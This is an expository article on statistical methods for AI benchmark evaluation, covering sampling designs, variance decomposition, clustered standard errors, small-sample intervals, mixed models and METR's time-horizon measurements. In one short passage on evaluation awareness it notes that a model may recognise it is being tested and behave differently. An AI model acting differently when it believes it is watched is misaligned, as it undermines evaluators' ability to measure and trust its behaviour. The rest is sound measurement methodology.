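# Choosing representative and stable test inputs for evaluating AI systems

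## What a set of test inputs is meant to show

To evaluate an AI system, evaluators run it on a limited number of inputs, grade the outputs and report a summary, usually the percentage the system handled correctly. They then use this result to draw conclusions about inputs they never ran, such as the questions customers will ask next month or the programming jobs a company might hand over. How far those conclusions hold depends heavily on which inputs the evaluators chose and what they did with them. A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with scoring rules that many evaluators can reuse. Most of the research concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, and agents, which are LLMs that use tools and take many steps on their own.

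### From a population to a grade

Suppose a bank wants to know how well a chatbot answers questions about card payments. The *target population* is all the inputs about which the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion, in this case every card question that customers will type over the coming year. The bank cannot sample from this population because customers have not yet asked most of these questions. It does have a log of last quarter's chats between customers and its human staff. This log is the *sampling frame*, the source from which the evaluator can draw items. It differs from the target population because it contains nothing about a card that the bank will launch in spring, and nothing from customers who preferred to phone.

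The evaluator draws one message from the log, in which a customer complains that a hotel charged her twice and that one charge still shows as pending. The message becomes an *item* when it is paired with what a grader needs to score the answer, here the two lines of her statement and a staff member's note that the pending charge is a temporary hold. If the evaluator samples Spanish-language messages separately to ensure there are enough of them, those messages form a *stratum*. Four messages from this customer about this hotel form a *cluster*. A chatbot that misreads the first will probably misread the others, so the four scores tend to be similar and provide less information than scores from four unrelated messages.

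The evaluator puts the item into a *prompt template*, which sets the wording and layout of what the model receives. The template might give the bank's standing instructions first, then the statement, then the message. The *harness* is the software around the model during the test. It sends the prompt, supplies a tool for looking up transactions, trims the conversation if it grows too long and collects the answer. A grader then marks the answer right or wrong. The grader may be a person, a program that looks for a fixed answer, or another language model with a scoring guide.

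A different choice at any of these steps can change the grade even if the model stays the same. The final percentage therefore depends on the items, the template, the harness and the grader as well as the model.

If the chatbot had already been in service, the bank could instead have used its *deployment traffic*, the inputs a released system receives from its users, as the frame. The evaluator could also have used *adversarially chosen inputs*, which someone selects or writes because they are likely to make a model fail. These inputs are useful for finding weaknesses, but the failure rate on them does not estimate the failure rate among ordinary customers.

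### One percentage, two questions

Suppose the chatbot answers 80% of 500 items correctly. A reader might take the 80% to mean how well the chatbot does on these 500 items, or how well it would do on the larger stock of questions they came from. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) defines *benchmark accuracy* as expected performance on exactly the items in the test, and *generalized accuracy* as expected performance on the wider population of similar items.

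The best single estimate is usually about the same for benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but the uncertainty differs. For benchmark accuracy the items are fixed, so the only uncertainty comes from *answer noise*, the variation in a language model's answers to the same item across runs. Running each of the 500 items a thousand times would determine the figure almost exactly. Generalized accuracy is also subject to *item noise*, because another draw of 500 items would have been somewhat easier or harder. Rerunning the original 500 does not reduce item noise.

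NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, plots benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy for GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. There can then be good evidence that model A beats model B on this benchmark, but not that it is better at questions of this kind.

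The wider interval assumes that the items were drawn from their population as if at random. Benchmark builders often instead write questions themselves or collect them from exams, and discard the ones that reviewers dislike. The population of "similar items" is then hypothetical, and the interval covers only the chance variation in drawing from it. It doesn't account for how those items differ from what the bank's customers ask.

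### Variation between items and within an item

The two kinds of noise add up exactly. Let *s* be the score a model gets when the evaluator draws an item *x* at random and runs it once. Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. The *law of total variance* is that the total variance of the score equals the variance between items plus the average variance within an item:

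$$\operatorname{Var}(s) = \operatorname{Var}_x\big(\mathrm{E}[s \mid x]\big) + \mathrm{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}(s \mid x)\big]$$

Here E[*s* | *x*] is the model's average score on item *x* over many runs. The law holds because any score's deviation from the overall mean equals its deviation from the item's average plus that average's deviation from the overall mean. When we square this sum and average over all scores, the cross term is zero because the deviations within each item average to zero.

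*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies the law of total variance to evaluation scores. Dividing the total variance by the number of independently drawn items gives the variance of the average score. The square root of that is the *standard error*, the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates, caused by chance in sampling. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the between-item part of the total variance *data variance* and the within-item part *prediction variance*. It also applies the law to a *paired comparison*, which compares two models by their score difference on each shared item.

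A population of two items is enough to show how the variance in scores splits into variance between items and variance within them. A consistent model gets the easy item right 90% of the time and the hard item 10% of the time, for a mean of 50%. The item averages lie 0.4 above and 0.4 below the mean, so the variance between items is 0.4² = 0.16. The variance within an item is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gets it right. This is 0.09 for both items, so the total variance is 0.25. An erratic model gets the same two items right 60% and 40% of the time. Its mean is also 50%, but the variance between items is 0.1² = 0.01 and the average variance within an item is 0.24. The total is again 0.25, because a right-or-wrong score with a mean of 50% always has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5. The two models can differ only in how that total divides.

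Now let the two items stand for two equally common kinds of question, and let each model take a test of 100 questions, fifty of each kind. If the evaluator collects several answers per item and averages them, the within-item part shrinks in proportion and the between-item part stays where it was. The standard errors, in percentage points, are these:

| What the evaluator estimates | Consistent model (90% and 10%) | Erratic model (60% and 40%) |
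|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy, one answer per item | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Generalized accuracy, one answer per item | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Benchmark accuracy, ten answers per item | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Generalized accuracy, ten answers per item | 4.1 | 1.8 |

Sampling ten answers per question makes the estimate of the erratic model's generalized accuracy much more precise, but it hardly helps with the consistent model, for which the evaluator needs more questions.

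A common mistake is to use the usual standard error formula for benchmark accuracy. Here, the formula divides the standard deviation of the 100 scores by the square root of 100, which gives about 5 points for either model. With one answer per item, that is right for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, by two thirds in the consistent model's case. NIST found the same pattern with real models, where simple averaging gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy and needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. After a single run, nobody could distinguish the two models by their totals, because each gets roughly fifty questions right.

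Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks and estimated the split with generalized linear mixed models, a form of regression. Two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, provide a real case similar to the example. "Penguins in a Table" consists of word problems about small tables, while "Formal Fallacies" asks whether a logical statement is valid. A group of the models averaged roughly 83% on both tasks. NIST reports that these models were more consistent on any given table question than on a Formal Fallacies question, but that their performance varied more from one table question to the next. Extra runs therefore help more on Formal Fallacies, and extra questions help more on Penguins in a Table. An evaluator who saw only the averages would have no reason to treat the two tasks differently.

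Differences between items often account for most of the total variance. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on second-language education with 1,000 tasks, each run three times, they made up 85–92% of it. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured the between-item share of the variance (the intraclass correlation) on a code benchmark and found values from 0.59 to 0.95. That range is wide for one protocol, which is a reason to measure the share for each model rather than assume it.

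*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) identifies prompt phrasing as another source of variation, besides items and repeated answers. Averaging over several equivalent phrasings reduces its effect. Temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are) and the scoring method, by contrast, are fixed choices, and running more items under one scoring method does not reduce that method's effect.

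### Reliability and validity

This arithmetic concerns *reliability*, which is whether a test gives the same result when repeated. Even a perfectly reliable test can lack *validity*, which is whether the result means what the evaluator claims it means.

Suppose the bank's log keeps only the chats that staff resolved without calling in a specialist. The evaluator draws 500 questions, fixes the template and the settings, and the chatbot scores 94%. It gets the same score the next day and on a fresh draw of 500 from the same log. But staff always passed disputed payments and suspected fraud to specialists, so no question about either could enter the test. If such questions make up a fifth of what customers will ask, and the chatbot gets half of them right, its accuracy on all customer questions is about 85%. Drawing another 5,000 questions from the log would only narrow the error bar around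 94%.

The bank's test lacks *external validity*, meaning that its result does not carry over from test conditions to real ones. *Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* (Keller, Steed and Bergman) gives the example of a claim about mathematical reasoning that rests on a model's accuracy at answering math problems. Even if the accuracy is beyond dispute, the claim that it shows reasoning needs a separate argument.

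### Three aims that conflict

Evaluators have to settle these matters on a budget. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out three aims for the evaluation protocol, meaning the full set of procedures from choosing items to scoring answers. The Network links government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It completed the document in July 2026. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), this is the Network's first best practice guidance.

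*Comparability* means that the protocol allows meaningful comparison across models, versions or dates. The Network wants scoring criteria and graders to be the same in every case. It is less strict about prompts and settings, because a prompt poorly suited to a model gives little information about what the model can do. *External validity* here means that the test should resemble real use as far as is practical in prompt format, interaction style and task complexity. *Cost control* means choosing the number of items and runs per item to balance statistical power (the chance of detecting a real difference) against money and staff time.

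The bank cannot have all three in full. If it redraws its items every quarter, the test keeps up with what customers ask, but a rise from 80% to 84% may only mean that this quarter's questions were easier. Keeping the old items makes scores comparable, but the test slowly goes out of date. Realism also costs money. If a simulated conversation costs ten times as much as a single question, a budget that covers 1,000 questions covers only 100 conversations. For a model that gets half of them right, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points with the questions and 5 with the conversations.

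Tuning a prompt for each model also uses up items. The Network warns evaluators against tuning prompts on the same items they will report scores on. As a rule of thumb, it suggests starting with a split of 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, though it notes that a very large set does not need such a large share for tuning. In a 500-item benchmark, this split leaves 100 to 150 items for the final score, which raises the standard error at 50% accuracy from 2.2 percentage points to between 4 and 5.

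Realism is also hard to achieve because of *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not its output mentions this. A model may behave differently when the input contains cues that suggest a test.

The Network offers no formula for trading one aim against another. It doesn't settle whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice, or which steps evaluators with limited resources should prioritize. Its guidance is for outside evaluators who reuse existing automated tests, and it doesn't cover building new tests, testing agents or interpreting results. These evaluators mostly choose between sets of items that other people assembled. The Network advises them to inspect items by hand where possible and to check their diversity, their range of difficulty and the risk that a model saw them in training. Those checks can reveal a poor sampling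 frame, but evaluators would then have to switch to a different benchmark.

### The status of NIST AI 800-2

The Network drew its three aims from NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released as an initial public draft on January 30, 2026. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. In the accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the center described the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary, and asked for comments by March 31.

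The practices in NIST AI 800-2 may still change, since NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by late November 2026. The Network's July guidance still cites the initial public draft. NIST AI 800-3, with its two kinds of accuracy, is a finished publication. The center has meanwhile changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports, and has turned to uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system adds to what its users can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated November 24, opened comments on a draft about these studies.

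## Drawing a sample of test items

Survey statisticians have already worked out the theory of sampling, and evaluators can use most of it unchanged. Suppose the sampling frame is again the bank's log, which holds 50,000 customer messages, and the bank can afford to grade the chatbot's answers to 500 of them. How the evaluator picks the 500 determines what the average score estimates and how large its error is likely to be.

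### Sampling designs

*Convenience sampling* means taking whatever is easy to get. An engineer might export last Monday's messages, or reuse 500 that a colleague labeled for another project. The average score on such a sample may be close to the average for the whole log, but nobody can calculate how close, because each message's chance of being included is unknown.

*Simple random sampling* gives every message the same chance of being picked, here 500 in 50,000, or 1%. The sample average is then *unbiased*, meaning that over many draws it would center on the log's true average. A single draw can still have an unrepresentative mix. If 4% of the messages are in Spanish, a draw of 500 should contain about 20 of them, but 12 or 28 would not be very surprising.

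In *stratified sampling*, the evaluator divides the log into groups called strata, decides how many messages to take from each, and draws that many at random. *Proportional allocation* gives each stratum the same share of the sample as it has of the log, so the Spanish messages get exactly 20 places. By the law of total variance, applied to strata instead of items, this removes the part of the error that comes from differences between strata. *Neyman allocation* gives more places to larger strata and to those whose scores vary more, since extra items add little where the model nearly always gets the same grade.

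Stratification helps most when scores differ a lot between strata and little within them. To build such strata for image classifiers, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, used the classifier's own confidence to group images by how likely it was to be right. Compared with simple random sampling, this made estimates about ten times more precise on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, about five times more precise on a set of car pictures, and no more precise on a third dataset. The gain depended on how well the confidence scores predicted the classifier's mistakes.

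In *cluster sampling*, the evaluator draws groups and then takes several items from each. The bank could draw 125 customers and use four messages from each, so staff would look up only one account for every four messages. The drawback is that scores from the same customer tend to be correlated.

*Unequal-probability sampling* deliberately gives some items a higher chance of selection than others. The bank might oversample complaints to get enough of them to study separately, and evaluators looking for rare failures do the same. The plain average of such a sample no longer estimates the average for the log, but there is a standard correction.

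### Weighting by the chance of selection

Let *N* be the number of items in the frame, *s*ᵢ the score on item *i*, and πᵢ the chance that the design selects item *i*. The *Horvitz-Thompson estimator* divides each observed score by its chance of selection:

$$\hat\theta_{HT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{s_i}{\pi_i}$$

An item with a 1-in-20 chance of being drawn counts for 20 items, itself and 19 that the evaluator didn't draw. The estimator is unbiased because item *i* enters the sum with probability πᵢ and contributes *s*ᵢ/πᵢ when it does, so its expected contribution is *s*ᵢ.

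Suppose the log contains 2,000 complaints and 48,000 other messages. The bank draws 100 complaints (a 1 in 20 chance for each) and 400 of the other messages (a 1 in 120 chance for each). The chatbot handles 50 of the complaints and 360 of the others correctly. The plain average is 410 out of 500, or 82%. Weighting each complaint by 20 and each other message by 120 gives (50 × 20 + 360 × 120) / 50,000, or 88.4%, which is the better estimate for the whole log.

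The same correction applies when unequal chances are a side effect of the design. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, and *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) examines what happens when an evaluator can run only 40 of them. In one design, the evaluator picks eight repositories at random from the ten that have at least five tasks, then picks five tasks at random from each. A task from the sphinx repository, which has 44 tasks, has a chance of 8/10 × 5/44, or about 9%, of being picked. In a repository with ten tasks, the chance would be 40%. Drawing repositories with equal chances made the plain average 3 to 4 percentage points too low.

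Weighting cannot correct for items that have no chance of being selected. If the evaluator takes all 40 tasks from a single repository, only three of the 12 repositories are large enough. Tasks in the other nine can never be selected, and as Qiu points out, no weighting of that sample gives an unbiased estimate for all 500. The disputed payments missing from the bank's log also have no chance of selection. Very small chances cause problems too, because an item with a 1 in 10,000 chance gets a weight of 10,000 and can dominate the estimate if it is selected.

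### Unknown chances and known usage

For most benchmarks nobody can say what πᵢ was. Their builders wrote or collected the questions instead of drawing them. Taking the plain average then amounts to assuming that every question in the target population had the same chance of inclusion. For a sample of fixed size, the error that this causes has a simple form:

$$\text{bias of the plain average} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\pi_i, s_i)}{\bar\pi}$$

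Here the covariance is taken over the whole population, and π̄ is the average chance of selection. Unequal chances cause no bias if they are uncorrelated with the scores. If builders are more likely to keep a question when models fail it, the covariance is negative and the benchmark understates accuracy on the population. If the chances are unknown, nobody can compute this bias, and adding items chosen the same way will not reduce it.

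A partial remedy is available when the evaluator knows how large each group is in real use. Imagine a general assistant whose users ask for writing 70% of the time, code 20% and math 10%. A benchmark with equally many items of each kind gives these scores for two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 90 | 80 |
| Code | 60 | 75 |
| Math | 40 | 60 |
| Equal weights | 63.3 | 71.7 |
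| Usage weights (70/20/10) | 79 | 77 |

With equal weights, B leads by more than 8 points. With usage weights, A scores 0.7 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 79 and B scores 77, so A leads even though neither model's answers have changed. If code stays twice as common as math, the two models tie when writing makes up 62.5% of use. A company that isn't sure whether writing makes up 60% or 70% of its use therefore doesn't know which model suits it better.

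Weighting a finished sample to match known group sizes is called *post-stratification*. It corrects only the mix of groups. If the benchmark's writing items are all short poems and users mostly want business letters, the writing score of 90 doesn't measure how well the system writes what users want, and multiplying it by writing's 0.7 share of use doesn't fix that.

An evaluator who can still choose the items faces a trade-off between the overall score and the scores of the groups. For model A and 300 items, the standard errors in percentage points are:

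| Allocation | Items (writing / code / math) | Overall score | Math score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100 / 100 / 100 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Proportional | 210 / 60 / 30 | 2.1 | 8.9 |
| Neyman | 177 / 82 / 41 | 2.1 | 7.7 |

Simple random sampling would give a standard error of 2.4 points for the overall score. The best allocation improves on this only slightly, so someone who also cares about the math score might reasonably accept the equal split. Neyman allocation also requires guessing each model's accuracy beforehand, and the best split for A isn't the best for B. A's 2-point lead doesn't look secure with a standard error of more than 2 points, though a paired comparison would be the right way to check it.

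### The standard error of a mean

The variance of an average of *n* scores is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by *n*²:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\operatorname{Cov}(s_i, s_j)$$

When the evaluator draws items independently, every covariance between different items is zero. That leaves *n* equal variances, so the result is Var(*s*)/*n*. Replacing the unknown Var(*s*) with the variance in the sample and taking the square root gives the usual standard error:

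$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}$$

For right-or-wrong scores, this is very nearly √(*s̄*(1 − *s̄*)/*n*), which comes to 1.8 percentage points at 80% on 500 items. The shortcut makes error bars too wide for fractional scores, such as partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the correct one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* criticizes Meta's report on its Llama 3 models for using it on such scores.

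With clusters, the covariances between items in the same cluster are no longer zero and have to stay in the sum. Writing *s*ᵢ꜀ for the score on item *i* of cluster *c* and estimating each covariance from the deviations gives the *clustered standard error*:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}, \qquad D_c = \sum_{i \in c}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)$$

Here *D*꜀ is the sum of the deviations in cluster *c*. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* derives an equivalent formula from a regression with only a constant. Squaring *D*꜀ gives the squared deviation of each item, as in the ordinary standard error, plus products of the deviations of different items. These products are mostly positive when scores in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the average. For example, a test might have four passages with three questions each, and a model might get every question right on two passages and every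 question wrong on the other two. The shortcut formula gives a standard error of 14 points for these 12 questions. The clustered formula gives 25 points, the same as for four independent questions. If the scores within a cluster are unrelated, the products cancel on average and the two standard errors agree.

Miller computed both kinds for Anthropic models on three benchmarks, and the clustered error was larger on all of them: 3.05 times the naive error on DROP, 1.88 times on MGSM and 1.10 times on RACE-H. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, while MGSM puts the same grade-school math problems in several languages. Cluster size explains part of the spread. The rest comes from how closely scores within a cluster agree, which the intraclass correlation ρ measures. For clusters of *m* items each, the clustered variance is larger than the naive one by a factor called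 the *design effect*:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

This factor is the square of the ratio of the standard errors, so ρ follows from the published ratios and counts:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Questions per cluster | Ratio | Approximate ρ | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 16.4 | 3.05 | 0.54 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 10 | 1.88 | 0.28 | 710 |
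| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 3.3 | 1.10 | 0.09 | 2,890 |

The values of ρ for DROP and RACE-H are rough because the formula assumes clusters of equal size, but DROP has large clusters, and the scores within them are closely related. On RACE-H, a model that misses one question about a passage is only slightly more likely to miss another. RACE-H therefore gives more information about a model's average than DROP does, with barely a third as many questions.

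### Few clusters

Since those 2024 measurements, Qiu has run a more direct experiment, holding the number of problems at 100 and varying how many sources they came from. He used GSM-Symbolic, which turns grade-school math questions into fill-in patterns and generates many variants of each. Over repeated draws, a small math model's average score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 patterns and one variant of each, and 9.2 points with ten patterns and ten variants of each. The intraclass correlation was about 0.74, so the design effect for ten variants is 1 + 9 × 0.74, or 7.7, and the 100 problems give about as much precision as 13 independent ones.

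Tasks from the same code repository were much less alike than questions from the same pattern, with a typical ρ below 0.04. Drawing 20 SWE-bench tasks from each of two repositories still gave a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 tasks drawn at random. Spreading the 40 tasks over eight repositories made the standard deviation slightly smaller than for the random draw. Only ten repositories were eligible, so this came close to stratification, which takes some tasks from every repository. In general, when the evaluator draws *t* of *T* clusters, the between-cluster part of the variance is multiplied by 1 − *t*/*T*. Qiu found that leaving out such corrections for a finite pool put predictions off by 13% to 35%.

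The clustered standard error is unreliable when there are few clusters. In the experiment with ten patterns, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score in only 51% of draws. A bootstrap that resamples whole patterns, which is closely related to the clustered formula, raised this to 85%. With two code repositories, the bootstrap's coverage was 53%. With one repository, its intervals never contained the true score, because a single cluster gives no information about differences between clusters. Estimating ρ from other data, such as the results of ten earlier systems, and widening the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect raised coverage on concentrated samples to between 93% and 98%. The same correction failed when the score was whether the model solved a problem at least once in 16 attempts, with coverage as low as 76%.

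### Small tests

Evaluators usually calculate a 95% interval as the average score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against relying on it with fewer than a few hundred items.

Intervals calculated from the standard error can be misleading on small tests. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, its estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though the model could still get other questions wrong. With 19 correct, the interval runs from 85% to 105%. Intervals on small tests are also too narrow on average, which is harder to notice. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions for models whose true accuracy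 they knew. At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and on smaller tests they contained it less often. Bootstrap intervals had the same problem because they resample the same few scores.

The *Wilson interval* corrects this with a small change. For each possible true accuracy *p*, it asks whether the observed score *s̄* lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, using the standard error that would hold if *p* were true:

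$$|\bar s - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The interval contains every *p* that passes. It always stays between 0 and 100%, and it doesn't collapse to a single point. For 20 out of 20 it runs from 84% to 100%, and for 19 out of 20 from 76% to 99%.

A Bayesian alternative begins with a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy as equally plausible. After *k* correct answers out of *n*, the plausible values follow a Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*) distribution, and its middle 95% is the interval. For 20 correct out of 20, this interval also starts at 84%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either method for a single model on independent items. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees its coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

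For clustered items, only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each cluster had the right coverage at every size tested. The comparison somewhat favors the Bayesian method, because the simulation drew the true accuracies from the same distributions the method used as priors. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones.

Nobody in this debate objects to using the normal interval for thousands of independent items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends it for evaluations with a large number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name an exact cutoff, and argue that evaluators don't need one if they use a method that works at every size. Convenience is no longer much of a reason to choose the normal interval, since Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, describes free software that computes Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals from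 a table of item scores. Both of these intervals assume independent items, so evaluators still need to deal with clusters.

### Mixed models

So far each method works directly from averages. The *generalized linear mixed models* in NIST AI 800-3 instead describe how the individual scores arise. In its simplest form, such a model looks like this:

$$\log\frac{p_{im}}{1-p_{im}} = \alpha_m + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim \text{Normal}(0, \sigma^2)$$

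The left side is the log-odds that AI model *m* answers item *i* correctly. On the right side, α is the AI model's ability and *u* is how easy the item is. The method is "mixed" because it estimates a separate fixed value of α for each AI model but treats the items' values of *u* as random draws from a population with spread σ. Generalized accuracy is the average of *p* over that population. If α and σ are both 2, the AI model has an 88% chance on an item of middling difficulty but a generalized accuracy of only 78%, because hard items lower the average more than easy ones raise it.

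Keller and colleagues fitted mixed models of this kind to the results of 22 LLMs on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual test of general knowledge. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimates of generalized accuracy were about the same as those from simpler methods. Averaging several runs of each question narrowed the intervals around these estimates somewhat, and the mixed model narrowed them further.

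The fit also estimates each item's difficulty, which a plain average does not. According to NIST, chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 LLMs, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the LLMs. Stratifying by those labels would therefore add little precision. An item with an extreme difficulty estimate is worth checking, since its answer key may be wrong.

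The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The simple form above assumes that item difficulties follow a bell curve and that, after accounting for differences in ability, each item is equally hard for every LLM. A benchmark made of trivial and nearly impossible questions violates the first assumption, and an LLM that has seen some items in training violates the second. NIST says that the intervals are more efficient when the statistical model is well specified, and that the method provides some means of checking this.

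A mixed model usually represents clusters by giving each one a random shift that all its items share. Mandujano Reyes (2026) shows in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* that this makes every pair of items in a cluster equally correlated, with the same correlation in every cluster. If that assumption holds, the mixed model and Miller's clustered formula agree. If some passages have nearly identical questions and others have varied ones, the mixed model uses a single compromise correlation, while the clustered formula still uses the actual deviations. A large gap between the two results therefore suggests that the mixed model doesn't fit.

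Fitting a mixed model can also fail without warning. In an early version of a simulation with weakly clustered scores, the software estimated the variance between clusters as zero, so the fitted model showed no clustering. Mandujano Reyes switched to the direct formula and found clustered standard errors about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the naive ones in three settings. Running the direct formula alongside any mixed model takes almost no extra work and would catch this problem.

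### A thin stratum: METR's longest tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, summarizes an agent's ability as a *time horizon*, the task length at which it predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR runs the agent six times on each task, fits a curve that relates success to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

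The curve is well determined near the crossing only if there are enough tasks of about that length, including some that the agent fails. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only 5 of those 31 had lengths measured by timing people, and the rest had estimated lengths. The expansion still lowered the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the point estimate to 2.3 times.

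Newer models soon passed the range that the suite covers well. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein as saying the measurement is "extremely noisy". On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page, with an estimate of at least 16 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55. It also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* attributes this to the small number of long tasks, since only 5 of the 228 were 16 hours or longer.

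If an agent solves three of five such tasks, the Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 23% to 88%. The curve gives a more precise estimate because it also draws on shorter tasks, but that estimate depends on success declining with length in the same way among the longest tasks as among shorter ones.

Thirty runs on the same five tasks give much less information than runs on 30 different tasks when many tasks give the same result every time. METR reports that a GPT-5 agent always solved about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that included the agent's time horizon at the time. It never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

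METR has since moved on from that suite. In November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports a new round of evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

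### Items that nobody drew at random

One objection to much of this is that the formulas describe the error of a random draw, but most benchmarks' items were not drawn at random. METR, for example, chose tasks that seemed useful and passed its quality checks. On this view, a standard error for generalized accuracy does not measure anything.

The usual reply is that the population is a modeling assumption. Survey statistics has two long-standing traditions, which Fogliato and colleagues describe as *design-based* and *model-based* inference. In the design-based tradition, the frame is fixed and all the randomness comes from the evaluator's draw. This tradition covers the bank and its log. In the model-based tradition, the evaluator treats the items at hand as draws from a larger "superpopulation", and the conclusions are only as good as that assumption. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* states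 this assumption openly, describing its population of questions as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. NIST wants evaluators to explicitly adopt a statistical model and disclose its assumptions.

The reply is sound if the evaluator actually states what the population is, because the size of the error depends on it. Qiu shows this with MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems that he sorted into 35 groups by subject and difficulty level. In one design, each new test contained all the problems from 12 of the groups, so the mix of subjects and levels changed from test to test. Ordinary 95% intervals then contained the true score only 58% of the time. In the other design, the mix stayed fixed, and the same kind of interval contained the true score 99% of the time. Both designs used the same collection of problems and model answers. The difference between algebra and geometry scores counts as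 error only if the imagined next test could have a different share of algebra, and the evaluator can't determine that from the data.

A clearly stated population can also turn out to be wrong. If the population is "questions that the same writers would produce under the same instructions", the evaluator can test it by commissioning more questions and checking whether the new scores fall inside the old interval. METR's January revision comes close to such a test. METR published old and new time horizons for seven models, and six of the new estimates fell inside the old intervals. The exception was a version of GPT-4, which dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, below the old interval's lower bound of 4.0. The test is lenient because the two suites share most of their tasks, while the intervals were meant to allow for an entirely new set.

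For models released since 2023, the revision also reduced the estimated time for horizons to double from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks likely came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and attributes this to updating the suite without rigid selection criteria. It concluded that it needs to define the distribution of tasks it wants to measure.

Passing such a test would support a claim about other items from the same source, but not about customers' questions. An evaluator who cannot name a credible population can still report benchmark accuracy, which requires no assumption about where the items came from.

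## How wording, format and test software change the score

A score also depends on how the evaluator runs the test, not just on which items were drawn. The bank could give the chatbot its hotel-charge item as an open question, or as a choice between four explanations labeled with letters or numbers, with the right one first or last. It could add two solved examples, change the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the customer's message) or use a harness that saves the model's notes from one step to the next. Any of these choices may change the grade, even though the correct answer stays the same.

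Small changes to a prompt can change the score partly because a language model computes the probability of each possible next piece of text from everything before it. Replacing a colon with a dash shifts these probabilities a little, which can be enough to change which of two nearly tied answers the model gives. The grade can also change even if the model chooses the same answer, for example if the grading program looks for "B" and the model writes "the second explanation".

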